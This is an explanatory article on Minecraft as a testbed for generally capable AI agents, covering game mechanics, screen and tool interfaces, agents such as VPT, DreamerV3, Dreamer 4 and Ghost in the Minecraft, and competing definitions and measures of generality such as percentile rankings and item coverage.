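# Generally capable agents in Minecraft and what would count as matching human performance

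## Minecraft and how an AI system plays it

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore, mine and build in a three-dimensional world of cube-shaped blocks. It has no required goal. The Swedish company Mojang Studios released the full version in 2011, and it has sold more than 425 million copies, making it the best-selling video game. Since the late 2010s, AI researchers have used Minecraft to test agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly observe a world, choose actions and see the results. The researchers want to know how wide a range of tasks one agent can manage and how its play compares with a human's.

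### Survival mode

The best-known tests take place in survival mode, where a player starts with nothing and has to find or make everything. Dirt, stone, ore and wood all come as blocks one metre on a side. The player breaks ("mines") a block, picks up the item that drops, and can then place it elsewhere or combine it with other items ("crafts"). To craft, the player arranges items in a grid according to a recipe and takes the product from a separate square. The inventory screen, which shows what the player is carrying, has a two-by-two grid. Bigger recipes need a crafting table, which the player has to craft first and place in the world.

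Health and food each run from 0 to 20. Monsters, falls, fire, lava and drowning reduce health. Food drops as the player moves and works; a well-fed player slowly heals, and one whose food reaches 0 starves. Monsters appear in the dark, on the surface at night and in caves at any hour. Zombies attack at close range, skeletons shoot arrows, and creepers walk up to the player and explode. The game has four difficulty settings (Peaceful, Easy, Normal and Hard), and monsters do more damage on the higher ones. On Peaceful, hunger does not matter and almost nothing attacks. The difficulty setting therefore matters when comparing experiments. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, ran their agents on Easy.

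A player who dies drops everything they were carrying and comes back to life ("respawns") at a set point, by default near where they first entered the world. Sleeping in a bed moves that point to the bed. The dropped items disappear after five minutes, so a player who dies far from their respawn point usually loses all their equipment.

Each new Minecraft world has different terrain, which the game generates from a number called the seed. The same seed in the same version of the game produces the same landscape of forests, deserts, oceans and caves. A world stretches 30 million blocks in every horizontal direction from its centre, so players see only a small part of it. Experimenters can fix the seed, which puts every agent on the same map, or draw a new one at random. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems), uses a fixed seed.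 Faldor and colleagues put their agents into a world that nobody had explored beforehand.

The game updates its world 20 times a second. Each update is a tick, and a full day and night last 24,000 ticks, or 20 minutes. An AI system may need a long time to choose an action. If it takes ten seconds while the world keeps running, 200 ticks pass, and a zombie can cross a clearing before the system acts. Some experimenters accept this and use a real-time clock. Others use a turn-based clock, which pauses the world until the agent acts.

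### From bare hands to diamond tools

Most items in Minecraft require materials and tools that the player must obtain first. Researchers call this order of dependencies the technology tree.

A player starts with an ordinary tree and can break its trunk with bare hands, getting one log from each block. Windows Central's *Minecraft guide* gives the first recipes: one log makes four planks, four planks make a crafting table, and two planks make four sticks. A wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. The first pickaxe therefore requires nine planks in all (four for the table, two for the sticks, three for the head), so the player needs three logs.

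The wooden pickaxe lets the player mine stone, which drops nothing when broken by hand. Three pieces of cobblestone and two sticks make a stone pickaxe, which can harvest iron ore. To make tools from the ore, the player must first smelt it in a furnace (eight more pieces of cobblestone) with fuel such as coal or spare wood. Three iron ingots and two sticks then make an iron pickaxe, which the player needs because weaker pickaxes destroy diamond ore without yielding a diamond. Diamonds lie deep underground, often close to lava. Three diamonds and two more sticks make a diamond pickaxe.

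In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed proficient players they had hired. The median player had a crafting table after about 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, but players got a diamond pickaxe in fewer than half of their 20-minute sessions. Progress is also easy to lose. A player who falls into lava with their only iron pickaxe has to get more iron, and perhaps more wood and stone.

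### The route to the Ender Dragon

The nearest thing the game has to a final opponent is the Ender Dragon. It lives in the End, one of three dimensions, which are separate worlds that players reach through portals. Play begins in the Overworld, the dimension with the forests and oceans. Between the two on the usual route comes the Nether, a cavernous place full of lava. (Mojang has announced a fourth dimension, the Sift, for 2027.)

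To enter the Nether, the player builds an upright frame of at least ten obsidian blocks and lights it. Obsidian forms where water meets still lava. Only a diamond pickaxe can harvest it, but a player with an iron bucket can instead carry lava to the site and cool it in place, block by block. An agent can therefore reach the dragon without obtaining a diamond.

In the Nether the player looks for a fortress, where floating monsters called blazes shoot fireballs. Blazes sometimes drop blaze rods when killed, and each rod makes two portions of blaze powder. The player also needs ender pearls, which come from Endermen, tall, dark creatures that teleport and attack anyone who looks them in the face. One pearl and one portion of powder make an Eye of Ender.

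Back in the Overworld, players throw an Eye to find the nearest stronghold, an underground ruin that may be more than a kilometre away. The Eye flies towards it, so two throws from different places give two lines, and the stronghold is near where they cross. The stronghold contains a portal that opens when all twelve of its sockets hold an Eye. A few sockets may already hold one, but a thrown Eye can shatter, so players usually collect some to spare.

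The End is a group of islands over a bottomless void. Crystals on top of ten obsidian pillars heal the dragon, so players normally shoot the crystals or climb up and smash them before attacking it. Killing the dragon opens an exit portal, and entering it brings up the credits and a long poem. The player then returns to the Overworld and can keep playing in the same world indefinitely. Killing the dragon therefore counts as "finishing the game" only by convention among players, although the game records the kill as "Free the End", one of its built-in milestones, called advancements.

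Xie and colleagues split this progression into eight stages: wood and shelter, stone tools and food, iron tools, diamond mining, Nether resources, the search for the stronghold, access to the End portal, and the dragon fight. An agent can attempt each stage separately, starting with a world and equipment that the experimenters have prepared. This lets them test the later stages even if the agent would fail in the first hour of a full game.

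### One log, mined two ways

An AI system can play through a screen interface, which means that it receives the game's picture and works the keyboard and mouse as a human does. Baker and colleagues built their agent this way, with a fresh choice of action for each of 20 frames a second. Take the first job in the technology tree. An agent that already faces a trunk must keep the mouse button down for 60 frames in a row, about three seconds, before the log comes loose. If it lets go on the 59th frame, the block recovers and the count starts again. Suppose an agent pressed or released the button at random, with even odds on every frame. Its chance of holding on for all 60 would be

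(1/2)^60 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000,000.

Crafting is laborious too, because the agent has to open a menu, move the cursor to an item and drag it to the right square.

Large language models cannot make 20 decisions a second, so Xie and colleagues gave theirs a coarser version of the same controls. One command returns a screenshot. Another holds keys, turns the camera or clicks for up to 400 ticks (20 seconds) and then returns a new screenshot. The agent can hold the mouse button for 60 ticks with one command, but it still has to spot the tree, walk up to it and aim.

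The alternative is a tool interface, a set of program calls that return the state of the game as text and carry out actions such as "walk to this point". Many of these interfaces use PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library for programming Minecraft bots that can also be used from Python. A Mineflayer bot joins a game server as another player would, but nobody needs to look at a screen. A program can read the bot's health, position and inventory, list the creatures and blocks around it, and make it dig, build, craft, fight or chat. Volunteers have written add-ons, including one that finds a walkable path to a given spot.

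With Mineflayer, a program finds the nearest log, sends the bot to it and calls `bot.dig(log)`. According to the library's reference manual, *API*, this call turns the bot to face the block, starts digging, and returns when the block breaks or something interrupts the digging. The log still takes three seconds to break, but the number of decisions falls from sixty to one. The library contains no strategy, so whoever writes the program chooses what to dig and in what order. In Faldor and colleagues' set-up, each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it, read the text that came back (such as a list of what the bot was carrying or an error message) and wrote the next program.

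Tool interfaces also differ in how much of the world they reveal. Mineflayer's block search covers the terrain that the server has sent to the bot, and a separate function checks whether the bot can see a block. A program can therefore locate iron behind solid rock. Information that a human player could not see is called privileged information, and some researchers filter it out. The "Basic tools" in *LiveCraft* report only blocks with a clear line of sight, while its "Macro tools" include buried ore and add ready-made routines for collecting materials and fighting the dragon. Two agents described as playing "through tools" may have had very different amounts of help, and scores depend heavily on that help.

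### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It starts with more or less random actions, receives a number called a reward whenever it does something the designers want, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. Baker and colleagues gave a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with larger rewards near the end. But an agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives, and with a screen interface, random play won't obtain even the first log.

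Imitation learning starts from recordings of people. The program sees what the player saw and learns to predict what the player did next. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training searches for the settings θ of a model π that minimise

−Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to moment t and aₜ is the player's action at that moment. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the actions people really took. To play, the model looks at the screen and does what a person would probably have done.

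Online videos of Minecraft are hard for an agent to imitate because they don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid players to record about 2,000 hours of play together with their keystrokes and mouse movements. On these recordings they trained a second model to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting an action in advance, because once the inventory has opened, it is obvious which key the player pressed. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of ordinary video for their agent to imitate. After learning to imitate people, the agent improved through reinforcement learning, in which it practised for reward.

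A language model used as an agent needs no training on the game. It has learned from a vast amount of text, and often images, to continue whatever input it receives. A surrounding program sends the model the goal and the latest observation, carries out the action or code the model writes in reply, and sends back the result, repeating this loop thousands of times. The model's internal settings don't change during play, so anything it learns while playing must be kept in the running transcript or in notes. Faldor and colleagues used a general-purpose coding agent of this type, with a private memory for each player and a shared one for the team.

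### Why researchers chose Minecraft

Minecraft attracts researchers partly because its tasks can require long chains of steps. To make a diamond pickaxe, a player first needs iron, which requires stone, which requires wood. Baker and colleagues estimate that the whole sequence takes a proficient human more than 24,000 consecutive actions. Reinforcement learning researchers had already taken up the game because such distant rewards are hard to find by trial and error. The game also generates varied worlds automatically, so an agent that has memorised where the iron is on one map can't use that knowledge on the next.

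Minecraft's popularity also made it useful for research. Baker and colleagues said they chose the game partly because so much video of it was available online, and their search for suitable footage found about 270,000 hours before filtering. Few other games could have provided that much. In 2022, Fan, Wang and colleagues released MineDojo, a research framework with a database of videos and text that players had put online, from which agents could learn.

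Players can also pursue almost any goal in the game. MineDojo came with thousands of tasks, many of them written in plain English. Some are steps on the route to the dragon, while others are unrelated, such as finding a desert pyramid or exploring an underwater monument.

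## What "generally capable" means

Broadly, a generally capable agent is one that succeeds at a wide range of tasks in a world, including tasks that nobody built it for. Researchers differ on the details, so two teams can use the phrase for agents that have little in common.

### Definitions from Minecraft research

In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) named "Generally Capable Agents" as their aim. They wrote that mastering all of the game's technical challenges would be like creating an AI capable of "autonomously learning and mastering the entire real-world technology". Earlier researchers had mostly tried to get agents to obtain a diamond, a goal that involves fewer than 5% of the game's item types. Zhu and colleagues aimed for a wider range of items, and their agent obtained each of the 262 Overworld items on their list at least once. They called this a first step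 towards agents that can "handle any task humans can accomplish in Minecraft".

That is much broader than obtaining a list of items. A player can also build a bridge, guard a village overnight or race a friend across a desert, and none of these adds a new item to the inventory. Zhu and colleagues also saw in the result the potential to match humans in "versatility and adaptability". The result is fair evidence of versatility within one type of task. It is weaker evidence of adaptability, because the agent could look up every recipe, which nobody can do for real-world technology, and its builders had written its basic actions by hand.

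Fan and colleagues, who built MineDojo, wanted agents that "learn and adapt continually to new goals", unlike the specialist programs that play Go or one Atari game superbly and can do nothing else. They argued that such agents need a world with an unlimited variety of goals, a large store of human knowledge to learn from, and a design flexible enough to pursue any task. In practice, the flexible design means that one agent reads its goal as an English sentence and uses the same controls for every task. Zhu and colleagues similarly objected that some earlier agents had the diamond goal fixed in their settings, so nobody could easily ask them for anything else.

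*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also expects the agent to find its own tasks. It describes generally capable agents as ones that "continuously explore, plan, and develop new skills", as human players do. A player who starts in a desert, for example, gathers sand and cactus before looking for iron. After learning to fight zombies, the player uses much the same skill on spiders, then looks for something else to try. An agent that carries out every order perfectly but never finds tasks of its own falls short of this standard.

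### XLand and the trouble with averages

Zhu and colleagues took the phrase "generally capable agents" from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). It describes agents trained in XLand, a 3D simulation that can produce a practically endless supply of tasks. Each task combines a world, a game and some co-players. The world is a walled arena of floors and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it. The game gives every player a goal made of simple relations, such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen. The co-players are other agents, who may help or get in the way.

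A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The player earns a point for each step that its goal is met. It sees the arena in first person and reads its own goal, but it never sees its score, so it has to work out for itself whether it has succeeded.

A goal can have up to three alternatives of three relations each, drawn from about 200 relations, so there are more than 10^18 possible goals. An agent cannot practise them all, so testers can always find one it has never seen. Stooke and colleagues kept 1,678 combinations of world and game out of training and ran each with seven different co-players, which made 11,746 held-out test tasks. They also designed 42 tasks by hand, including a version of capture the flag.

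Averaging an agent's points over 11,746 tasks gives too much weight to the tasks that offer the most points. If the best possible player would earn 800 points on one task and 20 on another, an agent could improve slightly on the first, fail the second completely, and still raise its average. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best score their trained agents could achieve on that task.

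An average score can hide complete failures. Suppose one agent scores 1 on 40 of 100 tasks and 0 on the other 60, while another scores 0.4 on every task. Both average 0.4, but only the first fails any task completely.

Stooke and colleagues instead sorted each agent's scores from lowest to highest and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. Agent A counts as better than agent B only if

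perc_A[k] ≥ perc_B[k] for every k from 0 to 50,

and A is strictly ahead for at least one k. In the example, the agent with 60 failures has 51 zeros and the all-rounder has 0.4 throughout, so the all-rounder wins. The measure ignores the top half of the scores so that brilliance on a minority of tasks cannot make up for failure on the rest.

Some pairs of agents remain unranked. If the uneven agent gets full marks on 60 tasks and the all-rounder gets 0.6 on every task, the all-rounder is ahead at the low percentiles and behind at the median, so neither ranks above the other. Stooke and colleagues accepted this. They wanted agents that rarely fail completely, are competent at as many tasks as possible, and have broad rather than narrow skills, and they argued that no single number captures all of these goals.

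They also recorded "participation", the share of tasks on which an agent earns at least one point. It turned out to be a poor guide to how well an agent plays:

| Agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two rounds of training | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five rounds | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation barely changed, while the score at the 10th percentile more than tripled. The final agent earned at least one point on every test task that a human could solve, but earning a point only requires the goal to hold for less than a seventh of a second. The median score can exceed 100% because it is measured against a set of other trained agents, rather than a human or a perfect player.

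DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) also objects to averages because they treat all tasks as equally interesting, but percentiles have the same problem. If a tester adds a thousand near-copies of an easy task, every percentile is likely to rise.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also reject a bare average, because it cannot distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. They arrange tasks by difficulty h and plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level. They then calculate how widely success is spread around its mean difficulty h̄:

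S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

and take 1/S as the measure of generality. An agent that succeeds on everything up to some difficulty and then stops has a small spread for the amount it can do. An agent with scattered successes has a larger one.

Under this formula, however, an agent that can only chop wood would get a much higher generality score than one that can do everything from wood to diamonds. For an agent that always succeeds up to difficulty H and never beyond it, S² = H³/12, so its generality is about 3.5 when H = 1 and about 0.11 when H = 10. The score is useful only for comparing agents that succeed about equally often overall.

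### Open-endedness

"Open-ended" often appears next to "generally capable". An open-ended world, such as Minecraft, has no single goal or fixed end. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for any system that produces a series of outputs, such as a laboratory that publishes papers or an agent that acquires skills. The system is open-ended for a given observer if its output stays both novel and learnable.

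The observer tries to predict later outputs from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the outputs up to time t. The series is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

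A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because it offers nothing new once viewers have learned what static is like. If someone keeps switching it to a different, arbitrary kind of static, each switch may surprise viewers, but the earlier kinds don't help them predict the next one, so the series is not learnable.

Whether something counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't understand them, or for an alien that already knows all about aircraft. The judgment can also change with time. Hughes and colleagues discuss a DeepMind agent that gained new skills in a later version of XLand for about a month of training, then levelled off.

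An open-ended system need not be generally capable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding moves that surprised professionals and that they could learn from, but it only played Go. It may have had weaknesses even there, since researchers have beaten reimplementations of its successor AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to copy. Hughes and colleagues write that "novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage". A Minecraft agent that kept designing new kinds of houses that people could learn from could meet their definition of open-endedness without being able to survive a night outdoors.

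### Four properties behind one word

Much of the disagreement comes from using "general" for four different properties.

Breadth is the number of different tasks an agent can do, which depends on which tasks are counted as different. Minecraft has separate names for oak slabs and birch slabs, so an agent can raise its item count by repeating a recipe with another wood. *EviCraft* (2026) compares how many item types Minecraft agents discover. Merging items that differ only in wood or dye colour lowered one DeepSeek model's count by 13.1 types but didn't change the ranking of the models. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the usual split into "narrow" and "general" with five levels, based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters.

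Reliability is how often the agent succeeds at each task. *General agents contain world models* (2025) includes it in a formal definition with two numbers: a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n, which is roughly how many sub-goals follow one another. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would get a diamond in 80% of attempts, the agent must get one in at least 72%, however well it does on other goals. Impossible goals don't count against the agent, because the best possible agent fails them too. The definition is hard to apply to Minecraft because nobody knows how often the best possible agent would succeed.

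Transfer is success at tasks the agent has not met before, and held-out tasks test for it. Wang and colleagues moved their agent to a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to obtain four items it had not been asked for before, including a compass and a golden sword. It obtained each one in all three attempts. New tasks vary in how much they resemble familiar ones. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives examples from the web. An agent that can book flights on one airline's site might be able to use another airline's, and one that handles shopping and returns might be able to handle hotel bookings and refunds. In Minecraft, new tasks range from a familiar job on a new map to an entirely new kind of job.

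Speed of learning is how quickly an agent gets better at a task it cannot yet do. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) puts this at the centre of intelligence. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), measured it separately from transfer, using the score on the first attempt to measure transfer and the improvement over further attempts to measure learning. The tasks were set in the later version of XLand, where players have to experiment to discover hidden rules, such as one that replaces two objects with a third when they come close together. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. With more attempts, the agent improved on over 80% of test tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

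Claims about learning speed should specify the unit of measurement. Stooke and colleagues reported that their agents could learn a difficult new task with about 30 minutes of extra training, but that training contained 100 million steps, which would take 154 days to play at the game's normal speed.

### Three invented agents

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. Imagine three:

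- **The script.** A programmer has written a routine for every item in the game. The routines work on any map and almost never fail, but the agent can do nothing else.
- **The specialist.** It chops wood, catches fish and fights zombies perfectly. It is useless at everything else.
- **The learner.** On its first attempt at any task, it gets 5% of the best known score. After an hour of play at that task, it is as good as a skilled human.

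Suppose also that the varied test set contains many kinds of task and that obtaining items makes up less than half of it. The definitions then give these verdicts:

| Standard | Script | Specialist | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain every item (Zhu and colleagues' milestone) | Yes | No | Yes, with an hour's practice per item |
| Do any task a human can do in the game (Zhu and colleagues' long-term aim) | No | No | Yes, after practice |
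| Keep adapting to new goals (Fan and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Explore and choose its own tasks (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Only if it also sets its own goals |
| Percentiles on varied held-out tasks, one short attempt each (Stooke and colleagues) | All zero | All zero | 5% throughout |
| Low failure rate on every goal up to a set depth (*General agents contain world models*) | Only if the goals are all items | Only on its own few tasks | Only if there is time to learn |
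| Output stays novel and learnable (Hughes and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, while new tasks keep coming and observers can follow |

The script is broad and reliable, but it cannot learn or transfer its skills to new tasks. If the test is a list of items to obtain, the script looks the same as an agent that worked out for itself how to get them. A tester can tell them apart by asking for something the programmer did not foresee, such as a bridge. The specialist passes only when someone chooses the goals to suit it.

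The learner is harder to judge. It beats the other two on the percentile measure but is still nearly useless on its first attempt. Because that measure only ranks agents and sets no minimum score, beating weak agents does not make the learner generally capable. The judgment also depends on the time limit. Zhu and colleagues allowed ten minutes of play when they compared agents on getting a diamond. The learner would almost certainly fail that test but would probably pass a two-hour version. If the tester wipes its memory after every attempt, it also starts each one as a beginner.

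People are closest to the learner. Someone who has never played Minecraft may die several times on the first night and be building castles a month later. Many AI agents are mixtures. In Zhu and colleagues' agent, a language model makes plans and revises them when something goes wrong, while hand-written scripts do the walking, mining and crafting. A test of how general such an agent is must include tasks that its scripts do not cover.

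## Measuring progress by items obtained

Researchers have most often judged a Minecraft agent by the items it obtains, using two measures. The success rate is the share of attempts at one task that succeed under stated conditions. Item coverage is the share of a list of items that the agent has obtained at least once. An agent can reach full coverage and still fail in most of its attempts to obtain many of the items.

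### ObtainDiamond

The diamond was the first item to become a standard test. ObtainDiamond was the main task of MineRL, a series of public competitions for learning agents. Under the rules in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), an agent starts with no items at a random position on a randomly generated survival map and has to get a diamond. The organisers wanted learning methods that need little practice, so they supplied recordings of human play for the agents to learn from. They also used different versions of the game and the recordings for development and final evaluation, which made it hard to win with a program hand-tuned to Minecraft.

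No team obtained a diamond in 2019, as the organisers reported in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They set the same task again, and the diamond competitions ran until 2021. When Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, the best result they found was a diamond in about 0.1% of 15-minute games, always with simplified controls.

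Simple arithmetic explains much of the difficulty. Suppose that getting a diamond takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and that the agent manages each one 95% of the time. Its chance of managing all 20 is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If obtaining an item takes 20 independent steps and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it will fail to obtain the item nearly two times in three. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, its chance of obtaining the item rises to 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. In a real game, the chance may be higher because the agent can often retry a failed step, or lower because one death can undo all the earlier steps.

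### VPT: imitation first, then practice

VPT, which Baker and colleagues trained on online video, was the first agent to make diamond tools. It played through the full screen interface, which it saw at 128 by 128 pixels. If it died, it continued in the same world.

After learning to imitate about 70,000 hours of video, the agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while players the team had hired made 5.44. After further training on videos of people starting new worlds, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. Further training on recordings of hired players building a simple house raised the number 213-fold, and the agent began to make stone tools.

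The team then let the agent practise for reward in ten-minute games. Wooden and stone items earned up to 1 point each, items that need coal earned 2, iron items 4, and a diamond pickaxe 8. Such a scheme can mislead an agent, because the quickest way to earn the points for cobblestone is to make a wooden pickaxe and dig straight down, which leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe.

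How far the agent progressed depended on what it could do before practice. An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the general video model built furnaces but never smelted iron. Only the agent that had also trained on the videos of new worlds obtained diamonds.

Practice can also destroy skills. While an agent is learning to chop wood, nothing rewards it for knowing how to use a furnace, and it may forget how before it ever has iron to smelt. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model:

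L = ρ · KL(π₀, π_θ).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the imitation model from before practice, π_θ is the agent in training, and KL measures how much their action probabilities differ. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% in each of about 4,000 rounds, ending near 0.03, so the agent became freer to depart from human habits as it improved. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

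After about 1.4 million practice games, or roughly 27 years of play, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and obtained a diamond in almost 20%. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12% for the hired players. So about one in four games that reached an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond, and about one in eight of those produced a diamond pickaxe. The finished agent could not be asked to do anything else, because it had no way to receive instructions.

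### DreamerV3: practice in an imagined world

VPT needed human play to get started, but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent could find diamonds without any. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

The DreamerV3 agent builds a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The agent plays the game and stores what it observes. The world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the game will continue. It generates sequences of 16 steps, starting from stored moments. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions in these sequences, and a third, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turn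 out better than the critic's estimate. All three networks keep training while the agent plays.

Sixteen steps are less than a second of Minecraft, so the critic has to account for everything further ahead. It estimates the return,

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, with γ = 0.997,

in which later rewards count for less. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for about 5% of its value. A diamond ten minutes away counts for practically nothing. The agent can still learn to reach it because it also earns rewards for the items on the way, 12 in all including the diamond.

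A game lasted 30 minutes or until the agent died. The agent used the simplified controls from the MineRL competitions, and blocks broke more easily than in the normal game, so it didn't need long button presses. Every DreamerV3 agent the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, while the most advanced item that any of the other learning algorithms they tried obtained was an iron pickaxe. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, whereas the video stage of VPT alone had taken nine days on 720. The same settings also worked on more than 150 other tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots.

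Finding a diamond at some point during training is weak evidence of reliability, though. Training for 100 million steps allows almost 2,800 full-length games, and a single diamond in any of them was enough to count as success. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that the agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find at least one. Zhu and colleagues listed its success rate as 0.01%, or one game in 10,000, in their comparison of agents.

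### Dreamer 4: recordings only

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it interact with the game. One reason was that a half-trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings, so learning by trial and error is often impractical outside games. They used only the 2,541 hours of human play, with keystrokes and mouse movements, that the VPT team had released.

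Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 labelled tasks, such as mining a log, and to predict when a task was complete. Finally, it practised those tasks inside the world model, where it could improve on what the players had done.

To check Dreamer 4's world model, the researchers had a person play inside it with mouse and keyboard. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier model of this kind, only 5 could be completed, and the model tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the simulated inventory sometimes change over time.

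The team then tested the agent in the real game, with the full screen interface, in 1,000 random worlds for an hour each. It reached a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%. Only seven games produced a diamond, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. The team prompted the agent with each task from a fixed list, so it did not have to work out the order itself.

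This is a strong result compared with those of other agents that learned without practice in the game. A version of Gemma 3, Google's model for images and text, reached an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after training to imitate the same recordings. VPT without its practice stage obtained sticks in 53% of games and mostly got no further. Dreamer 4 also used about 28 times less data than VPT, which learned from about 70,000 hours of video. Hafner and colleagues put the ratio at 100 because they count all 270,000 hours from before filtering.

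### How *Ghost in the Minecraft* works

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3.5, for planning instead of training an agent by trial and error. Their agent first breaks a goal into smaller ones. If the goal is an iron pickaxe, GPT-3.5 is given the recipe and some passages from the Minecraft Wiki, and it fills in a form with the item, quantity, materials, tool and any useful facts, such as the depth where an ore is common. Every material and tool on the form becomes a sub-goal with its own form. The iron ingots require iron ore and a furnace, the ore requires a stone pickaxe, and so on down to logs, which require nothing. The agent then works through this tree from the bottom up, so it has what it needs for each step before trying it.

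For each sub-goal, GPT-3.5 writes a list of structured actions of nine types: equip, explore, approach, mine or attack, dig down, go up, build, craft or smelt, and apply. To choose the types, the researchers had GPT-3.5 break down the 3,141 tasks predefined in MineDojo, then kept the most common actions and merged similar ones. A hand-written script carries out each action. When the agent explores underground, for example, the script digs a tunnel one block wide and two blocks high until the target comes into view. If an action fails, the script returns the reason and GPT-3.5 revises the rest of the plan.

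The agent also stores plans that work in a memory. Once the agent has succeeded at the same sub-goal five times, GPT-3.5 condenses the five action lists into one general plan, leaving out steps that worked only by luck. The next time this sub-goal comes up, the planner receives that plan for reference. To fill the memory quickly, the researchers had the agent practise each sub-goal separately, with the necessary materials already in its inventory.

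The table shows how much each part contributed on ObtainDiamond as the parts were added one at a time. Each row covers 40 ten-minute games.

| Parts in use | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with structured actions | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus sub-goals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Plus feedback on each action | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Plus recipes and wiki text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
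| Plus stored plans | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

The result depended on several parts. The wiki text and the stored plans each added about 30 percentage points to the diamond rate, but only when combined with all the parts listed before them. The scripts were also essential. When GPT-3.5 had to produce key presses and mouse movements itself, it never obtained even a crafting table, which is unsurprising because it received no picture of the game.

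### All 262 items, but how often?

Zhu and colleagues also tested the agent on a list of 262 Overworld items. They left out items that players can get only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests, finding a special structure or using a tool with the Silk Touch enchantment. The agent had 20 games for each item. If it succeeded no more than once, the researchers extended the test to 50 games, then 100, then 200. They set no time limit. An item counted as obtained if the agent got it in at least one game.

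By this standard the agent obtained all 262 items. On their project page, Zhu and colleagues contrast this with 30% for "all previous agents combined". That 30% is 78 different items from three agents: 13 for DreamerV3, 15 for VPT and 69 for DEPS, which pairs a language-model planner with a learned controller. The three counts add up to more than 78 because the lists overlap. The low counts for DreamerV3 and VPT mainly reflect their training, which was only for getting diamonds or diamond tools.

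Full coverage is easier to reach than it sounds when an agent has many attempts. If it obtains an item in 5% of games, its chance of getting it at least once in 50 games is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Coverage would probably exceed 90% even on a list made up entirely of items that the agent fails to obtain 19 times out of 20.

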